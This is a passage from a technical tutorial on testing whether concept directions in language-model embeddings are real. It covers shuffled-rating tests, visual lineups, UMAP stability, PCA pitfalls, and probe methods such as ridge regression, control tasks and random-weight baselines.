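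At the recommended ratio, we would need 10,000 sentences for 1,000 dimensions, but our example has only 200. If the search runs until it can improve no further, it will fit both the real ratings and every shuffled set perfectly, so we learn nothing from comparing them.

With 200 sentences the rule allows about 20 dimensions, so we could keep the first 20 principal components and search only those. The R² of a linear fit to random ratings would then average 0.10 and exceed 0.15 one time in twenty. We would miss any concept outside those components. Liu, Anirudh and colleagues suggest reducing the dimensions by projecting the data onto random directions instead, but only for data that occupy far fewer dimensions than each point has coordinates.

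This problem does not arise with large collections. The same study applied the method to embeddings of 1.28 million photographs from two image classifiers. One classifier produced 2,048 numbers per image, which gives 625 images per dimension, and the other produced 4,096. The broad categories separated better in the embeddings from the more accurate classifier, even though those embeddings had fewer dimensions.

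*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) proposes a similar procedure for two groups instead of a continuous rating. It finds a direction that separates the groups, projects the data onto it and measures the gap between the groups, then repeats all three steps with shuffled labels.

### The lineup

All these tests reduce the gradient to a number, but a visible pattern, such as a curved band or a patch of pleasant items in one corner, can be hard to express as one. A *lineup* tests the visual impression itself. We draw 19 copies of the map with shuffled ratings, place the real map among them at random, and ask someone to pick the panel that looks most different. If the real map looks no different from the rest, the chance of picking it is 1 in 20, so one correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

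*Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) shows six maps of Texas shaded by cancer deaths, which resemble coloured embedding maps. One is real, and the other five are simulated as if deaths had no geographical pattern. With only six maps, picking the real one gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17, which is weak evidence by itself.

A lineup works only if the observer has not already seen the real map (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014, *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*), which rules out the researcher who noticed the gradient. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2017), Loy, Hofmann and Cook also removed titles, legends and axis labels so that observers would not know what the data were about. Researchers usually ask observers which panel is "most different" and then why. Asking for "the smoothest change from left to right" would test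 only for that pattern.

If the projection used the ratings, each of the 19 panels needs a separate projection fitted to that panel's shuffled ratings. Grouped sentences need the restricted shuffles described above.

Several observers give stronger evidence than one. If five people each had an independent 1-in-20 chance of picking the real map, the probability that at least three would pick it is 0.0012. The probability is 0.023 for at least two and 0.23 for at least one.

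However, people looking at the same lineup do not choose fully independently, because an unusually eye-catching random colouring tends to attract everybody. Even if the real ratings have no connection to the map, the real panel may happen to be the most eye-catching of the 20, and several people will then pick it. If everyone always agreed, five correct picks would be no better evidence than one, and the p-value would still be 0.05.

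Accounting for people seeing the same panels can change the p-value considerably. In one of Loy and colleagues' lineups, 11 of 73 people picked the real plot. The simple calculation gives a p-value of about 0.001, while their adjusted version gives 0.017. *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, by VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, presents another method, which accounts for some panels being more interesting than others.

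Showing each observer a different set of 19 shuffled maps also helps, because one odd panel then can't influence everyone. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2018) recommends this with many observers. The real map still appears in every lineup, so observers' choices are still not fully independent.

A lineup isn't worth the effort for a straight gradient. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) notes that visual tests are generally unnecessary where a conventional test exists, and shuffling map R² is such a test. (A later section compares how well people and statistical tests detect the same patterns.) A researcher working alone can still look at a dozen shuffled maps before opening the real one, to see how much apparent structure random colours produce. Cook's slides call this the *Rorschach* protocol.

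### A group separation that noise could reproduce

In a 2010 study of paper wasps, Toth and colleagues compared gene activity in the brains of queens, workers, nest founders and gynes (potential future queens). They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups, and concluded that gynes' patterns differed most from those of the other groups.

Cook's 2015 slides show a two-dimensional discriminant plot of 48 wasps, 12 of each type, based on 40 randomly selected gene measurements. The four groups look clearly separate. She put this plot in a lineup with 19 others, which she made by shuffling the labels among the wasps and refitting the projection. The shuffled groups separated too, and she concluded that the real data look no different from randomly labelled data. When she repeated the lineup in a 2020 talk, *Making inference using data plots,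 with application to ecological statistics*, she guessed that nobody in the audience had picked the real plot.

Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015) say in *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* that the published wasp study "erroneously found real separation". Amy Toth, who led that study, is one of their co-authors. The lineup shows that this kind of plot would look much the same whether or not the four types have similar brains, so it does not prove that they do.

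With 48 wasps and 40 measurements, there are only 1.2 samples per dimension. An appendix to *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* calculates the effect of adding dimensions. If two groups of 15 items have no real difference between them and each dimension has a standard deviation of 1, the group means will still differ by about 0.29 on average in any one dimension, purely by chance. A projection can combine the dimensions so that these gaps all point the same way and add up.

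With 1,000 dimensions, the gaps add up to about 291 by chance, give or take 7. A real difference of 6 between the groups on one dimension would be obvious on a plot of that dimension alone, but it raises the total only to about 297, which is within the usual variation from noise.

In her 2020 slides, Cook suggests reducing the data with PCA before looking for the separating projection. She used the first 12 components for the wasps and reports that the problem went away. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't combine the small chance gaps between the labelled groups.

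### Rerunning the map with perturbed data

Shuffling the ratings tests whether the colours are related to the positions on the map, but it takes the positions as given. t-SNE and UMAP maps can change from one run to the next, so a common check is to run the method several times and see whether the picture stays the same. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) found that this check can support false patterns and cast doubt on real ones.

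One study ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. The researchers rotated and rescaled the maps to match each other as closely as possible, then measured how far the points still were from their positions in the first map. For some datasets, the maps varied a lot. For one made of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two people with the same data and settings could have reached different conclusions.

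Other maps hardly changed between runs, including some that showed structure the data did not have. One dataset was a three-dimensional cloud of points drawn from a normal distribution, with no clusters. Its UMAP maps had dense and sparse areas that reflected only random noise, yet a map of each point's median position over 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. Every run used the same points, so the same accidental clumps appeared each time. Someone who reran UMAP and got the same picture could easily have mistaken it for proof that the clumps were real.

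To expose such clumps, Nylund and colleagues added noise to the data or left out some points before each run, then combined the maps. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure without much effect on standard measures of map quality. More noise made the maps less accurate about close neighbours but often better at showing the broad arrangement. They suggest colouring each point by how far it moves between runs, or drawing an ellipse around the area it covers.

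That study did not use ratings, but the same approach can test a gradient. We could leave out a random 10% of the 200 sentences, redraw the map, refit the regression and repeat this 100 times. For t-SNE and UMAP, we would compare map R² across runs rather than the arrow's direction, because the arrow can point anywhere after each run. For PCA, we can also convert each arrow back to the full space and measure the angles between the directions. If map R² stays near 0.3 while the directions differ by 60 degrees, the gradient is stable but the concept direction is poorly determined.

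However, leaving out sentences can't replace the shuffling test, because any two samples of 180 sentences from the same 200 share at least 160. If the ratings lined up with the map by luck in the full set, they will usually line up in nearly every sample too.

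## Concept directions that the map does not show

A map with no visible gradient is weak evidence that the embeddings lack a concept direction. A PCA map leaves out any concept that varies little compared with other properties, as in the earlier example of sentences that differed mostly in length and topic. Such a concept also has little effect on the distances that t-SNE and UMAP depend on. A probe fitted to the full embedding can find the direction, but only with enough rated items.

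### A worked example

Suppose the 1,000 dimensions of our sentence embeddings are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. The first dimension has a standard deviation of 10, the second has 8, and the other 998 have 1. Suppose also that a sentence's rating, minus the average rating, equals its value on the 500th dimension plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

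Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the total is 100 + 64 + 998 = 1,162. The first two dimensions account for 14% of it and the 500th for 0.09%. The PCA map will be close to a plot of the first two dimensions, which are unrelated to pleasantness. With 200 sentences, the expected map R² is about 0.01, the same as for shuffled ratings.

Yet the 500th dimension predicts the ratings very well. The variance of the ratings is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and only the 0.25 is noise, so the best possible R² is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.80.

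A t-SNE or UMAP map would do no better. The squared distance between two sentences averages 2 × 1,162 = 2,324, and the 500th dimension contributes only 2 of this. A sentence's nearest neighbours will therefore be about as varied in pleasantness as any other sentences. (A later section covers real t-SNE plots that show no structure where classifiers succeed.)

### How much data a probe needs

We fitted arrows to maps with ordinary least squares regression, and here we apply it to all 1,000 dimensions. With 10,000 sentences, errors in the 1,000 estimated weights add about 0.25 × 1,000/8,999 = 0.028 to the noise variance of 0.25. This gives a held-out R² of 1 − 0.278/1.25 = 0.78, almost the maximum.

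With only 200 sentences, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the ratings exactly. A common choice is *minimum-norm least squares*, which takes the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its R² on new sentences is only about 0.11.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) explains that this failure occurs partly because the weights can only be a combination of the embeddings in the fit. Our 200 embeddings span 200 of the 1,000 dimensions, so on average they capture a fifth of the true direction's squared length. The missing four-fifths adds 0.80 to the prediction error, and fitting the noise adds another 0.06. With the original noise of 0.25, the total error is 1.11, so the score is 1 − 1.11/1.25 = 0.11. This calculation assumes we first rescale all dimensions to equal variance. Without rescaling, the score is about 0.10.

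The same formulas give the expected score for other numbers of sentences:

| Sentences in the fit | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.20 |
| 900 | −1.10 |
| 1,100 | −1.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the average rating every time. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) shows mathematically that the error of this kind of fit peaks when the number of dimensions is close to the number of items. Regularised probes, which the next section covers, reduce the problem.

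With 200 sentences, both the map and this probe miss a direction that could predict the ratings with an R² of 0.80. A low held-out score from a small dataset is no better evidence that a direction is absent than the lack of a gradient on the map. The exact figures depend on assuming that the dimensions are independent and Gaussian. In real embeddings, the dimensions are correlated and their variances usually fall off more gradually.

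In the example, checking the 1,000 dimensions one at a time would also reveal the concept, because the 500th dimension correlates with the ratings at 0.89. This rarely works in real embeddings, where a concept is usually spread over many dimensions.

### Language in multilingual models

In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found a concept hidden in this way in real models. They studied 21 language models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, using 1,012 sentences, each in the same ten languages.

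At every layer, they fitted three linear probes to predict the language. The first used the full activations, the second used only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance (always at least two), and the third used the remaining components. They fitted the probes on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The probe on the full activations was at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. The probe on the main components varied much more:

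| Models | Components holding 98% of the variance, at one layer per model | Accuracy from those components |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (1.1 billion parameters and above), Qwen3, SmolLM3 | 2 | Falls to about 9% in the middle layers |
| BLOOM-560M | 20 | Falls to 77% at its lowest |
| OPT, XGLM | 464 to 3,477 | Close to that of the full activations at every layer |

In layers where the probe on the main components did no better than chance, the probe on the remainder was 96–99% accurate. This happened in layers 7 to 19 of the 30 in BLOOM-7.1B, in between 19 and 23 consecutive layers in each Qwen3 model, and in layers 1 to 28 of the 36 in SmolLM3.

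A two-dimensional PCA map of one of these layers could therefore keep 98% of the variance and still be useless for separating the languages with straight lines. Analysts often quote the share of variance as evidence that a map is faithful, but here it would be misleading. A curved arrangement of the languages could still be visible, since the probes tested only for linear separation.

In OPT and XGLM, the remainder held little information about language. A map might still not show the language, because it can display only two or three of the main components, which numbered in the hundreds or thousands.

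The same problem undermines a published measure of how far a model's languages share representations. The measure keeps only the components that together account for 98% of the variance in the activations, then counts how many tokens look more typical of another language than of their own. For Qwen3-8B, 90% of tokens did, which would normally suggest extensive sharing. Holmström and colleagues argue that the figure is this high only because the retained components form a plane that leaves out information about language.

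### Harm ratings

Language is a category, whereas Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, used human ratings on a continuous scale. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts that someone might send to an AI assistant, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They then averaged the final-layer activations of Qwen3-4B over each prompt's tokens and ran PCA on the results. (They give the length of each embedding as 4,096, but Holmström and colleagues list 2,560 for this model.)

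The first 42 components explained 64% of the variance, and the first 119 explained 95%. A regression on the first 42 predicted the harm ratings with an R² of 0.339. Li and colleagues then applied the lasso, a method that drops weak predictors, to all 119. It kept 70 and reached an R² of 0.391. For comparison, 42 descriptive features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, gave an R² of 0.273.

Li and colleagues treat 0.391 as a practical upper bound for a sparse linear model of this kind. But they report no held-out score for the components, and 150 prompts are very few for this many predictors. If the outcome is each prompt's average rating, an ordinary regression on 42 unrelated predictors would reach an R² of about 42/149, or 0.28, by chance.

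If the regression predicts individual ratings, the chance level is lower, but so is the highest possible score, because no property of a prompt can explain why two people rate it differently. The paper's description of the regression fits either reading. Li and colleagues used 100 prompts to align the safety models they evaluated and 50 to test them. The same split would give a fairer score for the components.

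The study does not report how well the first two components predict harm, so it is unclear whether a map would show a gradient. The gain from 0.339 to 0.391 may come from real information in the later components or just from the extra predictors.

### How far down the list concepts lie

Some concepts do lie mostly within the first hundred or so components. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), keeping only the first 64 components changed a standard measure of probe accuracy by less than one percentage point. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), models read sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and probes had to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Most of this information was in the first 64 to 128 components, and the harder sequences needed more of them. With only a few components, the probes did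 worst in the middle layers.

These results support using PCA to shrink embeddings before fitting a probe, but 64 components are far more than a map can show. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* also justifies dropping later components because each holds well under 1% of the variance, but low variance is not a safe reason in general. In several of the multilingual models, almost all the readable information about language was in the last 2% of the variance.

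Variance can also be a poor guide to what a model uses. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) studied six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of the smaller GPT-2 model, two directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along them, while keeping the average, did not harm the model's next-token predictions.

Keeping only the first 32 components, by contrast, raised the model's perplexity from 29 to 269. (Perplexity here measures how badly the model predicts text, and is unrelated to the t-SNE setting of the same name.) Quemy also found that pushing the activations along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output only about a fifth as much as equally large pushes in random directions.

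The final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models did not show this split between variance and function, although a single direction dominated the middle layers of the Qwen models. So whether the main components affect the output depends on the model and the layer.

Whether a map shows a concept direction can also depend on the texts. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that the first principal component was perpendicular to the directions relevant to the task in some datasets and close to them in others. Its examples of the two cases both use film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and they appear to come from the same layer of the same small model. So even if a concept doesn't show up in a map of one set of sentences, it may show up in a map of another.

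### Making a hidden direction visible

There are several ways to keep looking without fitting a probe to all 1,000 dimensions. Each of them narrows what a gradient would show.

The easiest option is to plot the ratings against each of the first 50 components instead of only the first two. As with trying many ratings, this increases the risk of a chance match, and correcting for 50 attempts raises the correlation threshold from about 0.14 to 0.23. A gradient on the 40th component would mean that pleasantness is a minor source of variation among these sentences.

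This method works only if the concept's variance differs enough from that of other properties for PCA to give it its own component. It fails in the worked example, where pleasantness, the 500th dimension, is one of 998 with equal variance. PCA can't separate it from the others, so it spreads pleasantness across all the later components, and no single plot shows a clear gradient.

*Removing dominant components* and redrawing a PCA map is the same as plotting the later ones. If the top two are removed, the third and fourth become the first and second. Removal affects t-SNE and UMAP maps more because it changes the distances between sentences. When Holmström and colleagues removed the top two components from sentence embeddings at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the narrow cone of points became a much more even cloud.

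Any gradient found after removing components describes only what is left, and the removed components may have contained part of the concept or something else important. In one case from *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at one layer made a model drop its usual response format and answer directly. Finding the components to remove in separate, neutral texts, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their emotion vectors, can reduce this risk.

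*Restricting the items* means choosing sentences that differ little apart from the concept we are looking for. If length and topic dominate the map, we could collect 200 sentences of ten to twelve words, all about family visits. Pleasantness would then account for a larger share of the variance among them. Any gradient we found would be evidence only about short sentences on family visits until we tested it on others.

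Leaving out a few items is sometimes enough to remove a dominant component. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first component held 96.66% of the variance across 9,811 GPT-2 tokens. It mostly separated the first token of each text from all the others. Leaving out those first tokens, at most 128 in all, reduced the first component's share to 3.89%. In Pythia-160M, the same step reduced it only from 92.41% to 88.16%. Leaving out first tokens makes the result slightly less general, since it no longer covers them.

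*Contrasting pairs* are the most extreme form of restriction. For each of 100 situations, we write one pleasant and one unpleasant sentence that are otherwise as similar as possible, such as "Her brother came home safe" and "Her brother came home hurt". Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels what the two sentences share.

Suppose the two sentences in each pair of the worked example have the same values on the first two dimensions. They differ by 2 on the 500th, and they differ randomly on the other 997, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each. Averaging the 100 differences leaves 2 on the 500th dimension and shrinks the random differences to about 0.03 each. The squares of those random differences add up to about 997 × 0.03² ≈ 0.9, compared with 4 for the 500th dimension. The average therefore has about 4/4.9, or 82%, of its squared length along the true direction.

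Scores along this direction would predict the ratings of ordinary sentences with an R² of 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.65. The minimum-norm probe reached only 0.11 with the same number of sentences. We can use the direction as one axis of a new map of the original sentences. We did not use their ratings to choose the direction, so the ordinary shuffling test applies.

We can also run PCA on the differences to see whether the pairs vary in more than one way. We should choose the order of subtraction at random for each pair. If we always subtract the unpleasant sentence from the pleasant one, PCA's centring step will remove the average difference, which we want to see.

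The first component of the differences may still not contain the concept. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined pairs of true and false statements in the language model Llama-2-7b. They took activations at either the answer token or the full stop after it, then measured how accurately each component of the differences identified the true statement, where guessing would give 50%.

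| Statements | Token | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | Answer | 99% | 63% | 55% | 41% |
| Which country a city is in | Full stop | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% |
| Comparisons | Answer | 100% | 47% | 53% | 45% |
| Comparisons | Full stop | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% |

For the comparisons, even a three-dimensional map of the differences at the full stop would miss the component that separates true from false.

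Pairs are also less general than the other methods. They need careful writing, they usually contrast two extremes instead of covering the whole scale, and the resulting direction may reflect another difference within the pairs. Schouten and Bloem found an example of this last problem in a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. Using a method related to PCA, they found that the strongest direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, such as "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". The second direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time.

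They suggest checking how strongly each direction stands out. One clearly dominant direction suggests that the pairs isolate a single property, though it may not be the intended one. Our pairs could have the opposite problem to theirs. A brother who comes home hurt is more surprising than one who comes home safe, so a direction that seems to track pleasantness could partly track how expected an event is.

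## Fitting a probe, and how probes mislead

A probe can find concept directions that a map leaves out, but it can also find directions that fit the ratings by chance or for reasons unrelated to the concept. A careful procedure prevents some of these failures, and the others need separate checks.

### The procedure

For the 200 sentences, the steps are:

1. Split the sentences into five parts, keeping sentences from the same story or on the same topic together.
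2. Choose the type of probe before looking at any scores.
3. Set one part aside. Use the other four to choose settings such as the layer or the strength of a penalty by *cross-validation*: fit the probe on three parts, score it on the fourth, rotate, and keep the setting with the best average.
4. Refit the probe on all four parts and predict the ratings in the part set aside. Repeat this for each of the five parts, so that every sentence gets a prediction from a probe fitted without it.
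5. Report the held-out score with an interval.
6. Run the same procedure on baselines, such as sentence length alone.

The interval matters because small test sets give very uncertain scores. If predicted and actual ratings correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60 for 200 independent sentences, and from 0.22 to 0.70 for 40. Sentences from the same story are not independent, so we would resample whole stories. With 20 stories, we would draw 20 at random with replacement, recompute the score, repeat this many times and report the range of the middle 95% of scores.

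### Ridge regression and difference of means

*Ridge regression* is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If yᵢ is the rating of sentence i, it chooses w and b to minimise

the sum over all sentences of (yᵢ − b − w·xᵢ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀₀²).

With λ = 0, ridge regression is ordinary least squares. Larger values pull the weights towards 0 and the predictions towards the average rating. The penalty shrinks the weights most along directions where the data vary least. If the squared scores on a principal component add up to s, ridge keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the weight that least squares would give that component. With λ = 200, a component with s = 20,000 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with s = 200 keeps half.

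Ridge assumes that the rating changes along a straight line and the errors are about equally large for all sentences. It also assumes that no direction needs a very large weight, which is a disadvantage for a concept that varies little. In the earlier example of a hidden direction, the best penalty would raise the held-out R² from −1.10 to about 0.46 with 900 sentences, but only from 0.11 to about 0.12 with 200.

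*Difference of means* is for two classes. We average the embeddings of the pleasant sentences, average those of the unpleasant ones, and subtract:

w = (pleasant average) − (unpleasant average).

For ratings, we can multiply each centred embedding by its rating minus the average rating, then add up the results. Both versions assume that other properties average out, so that pleasant sentences, for example, are as long and as formal as unpleasant ones.

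A difference-of-means probe has no weights to tune, but chance differences between the two class averages still add up across dimensions. With 100 sentences per class and 1,000 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, chance alone puts the averages about 4.5 apart, which can easily exceed the real difference.

### Seed words, ratings or both

When a probe has far more weights than there are ratings to fit, a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that it has found the concept. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) fitted directions to people's ratings of objects and got a perfect fit every time, both with the real ratings and after shuffling them among the words.

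Erk and Apidianaki's study is probably the closest test of whether human ratings can identify a concept direction. It uses ratings that Grand and colleagues collected for items in nine categories, such as animals, clothing and cities, on features such as size, danger and wealth. Most categories have 50 items. Erk and Apidianaki added 1,160 words rated for complexity and 1,274 rated for formality. They tried GloVe embeddings, an older type that gives each word one fixed list of 300 numbers, and activations from the language models BERT and RoBERTa, averaged over up to ten sentences per word.

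They compared five ways of choosing a direction w:

- *Seed words.* Average the differences between opposites, such as "safe" and "dangerous", as Grand and colleagues did.
- *Ratings.* Minimise the sum of (w·xᵢ − cyᵢ − b)², where c and b adjust the scale.
- *Ratings and seed words as items.* Add the seed words to the rated words, with ratings beyond the most extreme real ones.
- *Ratings and seed direction.* Minimise α × (the sum above) + (1 − α) × (1 − the cosine between w and the seed direction). Small values of α worked best, such as 0.02.
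- *Everything.* Use the seed words both as items and as a direction.

The score is the share of word pairs that a direction puts in the same order as the human ratings. Each pair includes at least one word left out of the fit, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Direction chosen from | Object features, GloVe | Object features, BERT | Object features, RoBERTa | Complexity, GloVe | Formality, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
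| Seed words | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ratings | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ratings, seed words as items | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Ratings, seed direction | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Everything | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Fitting to ratings alone did worse than ranking words by frequency, which scored 0.58 for object features. About 40 rated words are too few to determine 300 weights, and the formula for the ratings-only method has no penalty to compensate. Erk and Apidianaki did not test ridge regression, so we can't tell from their result how well a penalised probe would have done.

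Combining all the information helped most where the seed words had scored lowest. The average gain was 27.3 percentage points in the lowest-scoring fifth of cases and 1.7 in the highest-scoring fifth. The score for the speed of sports rose from 0.46 to 0.78, while the score for the gender of first names stayed at 0.87.

The scoring probably exaggerates these gains. A method could reproduce the ratings of its training words perfectly, give every new word the average rating, and still correctly order about 75% of the pairs that contain one new word and one training word. A seed direction does not have this advantage, because it is not fitted to the training words.

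Erk and Apidianaki print two rankings that allow a fairer comparison, limited to pairs in which both words are new. For 13 animals ranked by size, the combined method orders 82% of the pairs correctly and the seed words 63%. For 21 items of clothing ranked by wealth, the combined method gets 73% and the seed words 79%. However, the study's own score for that clothing ranking, from different splits of the data, is higher for the combined method (0.82) than for the seed words (0.62).

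The size of the errors is also a reason for caution. The ratings have a variance of 1, so guessing the average gives a mean squared error of about 1. For object features, the combined method's median error was 0.7 with GloVe but about 2 with BERT and RoBERTa. The combined method was much better than the seed words at predicting ratings on the right scale, but it beat guessing the average only with GloVe.

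Seed words also proved useful in later work. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) fits directions to the order of pairs of items instead of their exact ratings, and reports that Erk and Apidianaki's method "flounders when no seed axis is given". *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports that in large language models too, directions defined by opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" correlate highly with human ratings.

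We could get a seed direction for our 200 sentences from the pleasant and unpleasant pairs in the previous section. We could then change the ridge penalty so that it pulls w towards a multiple of that direction instead of 0. The probe would stay close to the seed direction when we had few ratings, and depend mostly on the ratings once we had many.

### A probe that learns the task itself

A held-out score can still be misleading if the training and test items have elements in common. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Common words appear in both sets, so a probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun without finding anything about grammar in the activations.

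In the *control task*, each distinct word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it for every occurrence. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
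| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random labels right. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrict such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, penalties on the weights and fewer training examples could improve it, although the right setting was sometimes hard to find.

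Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, when in English the word can be a noun or a verb. The best probe for such a task simply memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, and reports that this measure works without tuning the probe for selectivity.

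*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy depends on the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers supports this doubt, because the same linear probe memorised random labels better from one layer than from the other.

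Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a standard check. The control has to match whatever a probe could exploit in a particular dataset. Each of our 200 sentences appears only once, so a probe can't memorise repeated sentences, but it could recognise which of 20 stories a sentence comes from. We can test this by giving every sentence in a story the same random rating. A probe may predict these ratings well from names and places if we split the sentences at random, but it can do no better than chance if we keep each story in one part of the split, as in step 1.

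*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper uses two controls to check for this. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

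The paper measures accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is what random guessing would score). All 50 of its main probes beat the control with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they detected more than position.

### A confound in every part of the data

Held-out scores do not rule out confounds, for the same reason that holding back half the sentences did not rule them out for maps. The length baseline in step 6 is a first check, because a probe that uses only length will score no better than the baseline.

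A stronger check is to collect new sentences that have the concept without the confound, or the confound without the concept, such as short pleasant sentences and long unpleasant ones. If length and pleasantness correlate at −0.6 in the new set, the predictions of a probe that depends only on length will also correlate with the ratings at −0.6. The predictions of a probe that depends on pleasantness will still correlate positively with them. Adding some of the new sentences to the training data makes length less useful to the probe, but we then need other sentences of this kind for the test.

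### What an untrained network contains

A network with random weights gives each word an arbitrary list of numbers. Averaging these lists over a sentence's tokens produces a rough record of which words the sentence contains. A probe can learn from these records that "sour" and "hurt" tend to occur in unpleasant sentences, so it may predict the ratings of new sentences fairly well even though the network has learned nothing.

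*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating an analysis on the same architecture with randomised weights and comparing the results. In the paper's tests on probing, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. The title refers to a demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

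If a probe reaches a held-out R² of 0.45 on our trained model and 0.30 on a randomised one, only 0.15 of the score comes from training. We can repeat the comparison with 19 sets of random weights, and if the trained model scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

This test measures something different from shuffling the ratings. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with human brain recordings, describes random-weight models as a matched reference. Comparing a trained model with them shows how much training adds beyond the architecture, the way the text is split into tokens and the fitted probe, but not what it adds. The extra 0.15 might come from a better representation of topic, which happens to vary with pleasantness.

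### Information that the model does not use

Activations can also hold information that has no effect on the output, as in the earlier network with three units. Such information can make a fact about the dataset look like a feature of the model. Suppose another network has two units and outputs the absolute value of a number x. The first unit holds x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second holds −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The output is their sum. For x = −3, the units hold 0 and 3, and the output is 3.

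A linear probe that subtracts the second unit from the first gets −3, the original number with its sign. It will recover the sign of every new number too, although the output never depends on it. If the positive numbers in our dataset all come from formal texts and the negative ones from informal texts, a probe for formality will also be perfect. The link between sign and formality comes from the dataset, and the network doesn't use it.

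A model computes its activations from its inputs, so patterns in the inputs can remain in the activations even if later layers don't use them. Some researchers conclude from this that we cannot find the features a model uses by studying one layer's activations in isolation.

An intervention can expose the problem in this example. Adding 1 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second moves the activations along the probe's direction but leaves the output unchanged. The random-weight comparison would not reliably catch the problem, because the trained network does contain the sign.

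Erk and Apidianaki point out that linguists and cognitive scientists mainly need a direction that tracks the property, and care less about whether the model uses that direction for a task. Anyone who wants to explain or change the model's behavior also needs to know whether it does.

### Why the best predictor can miss the concept's direction

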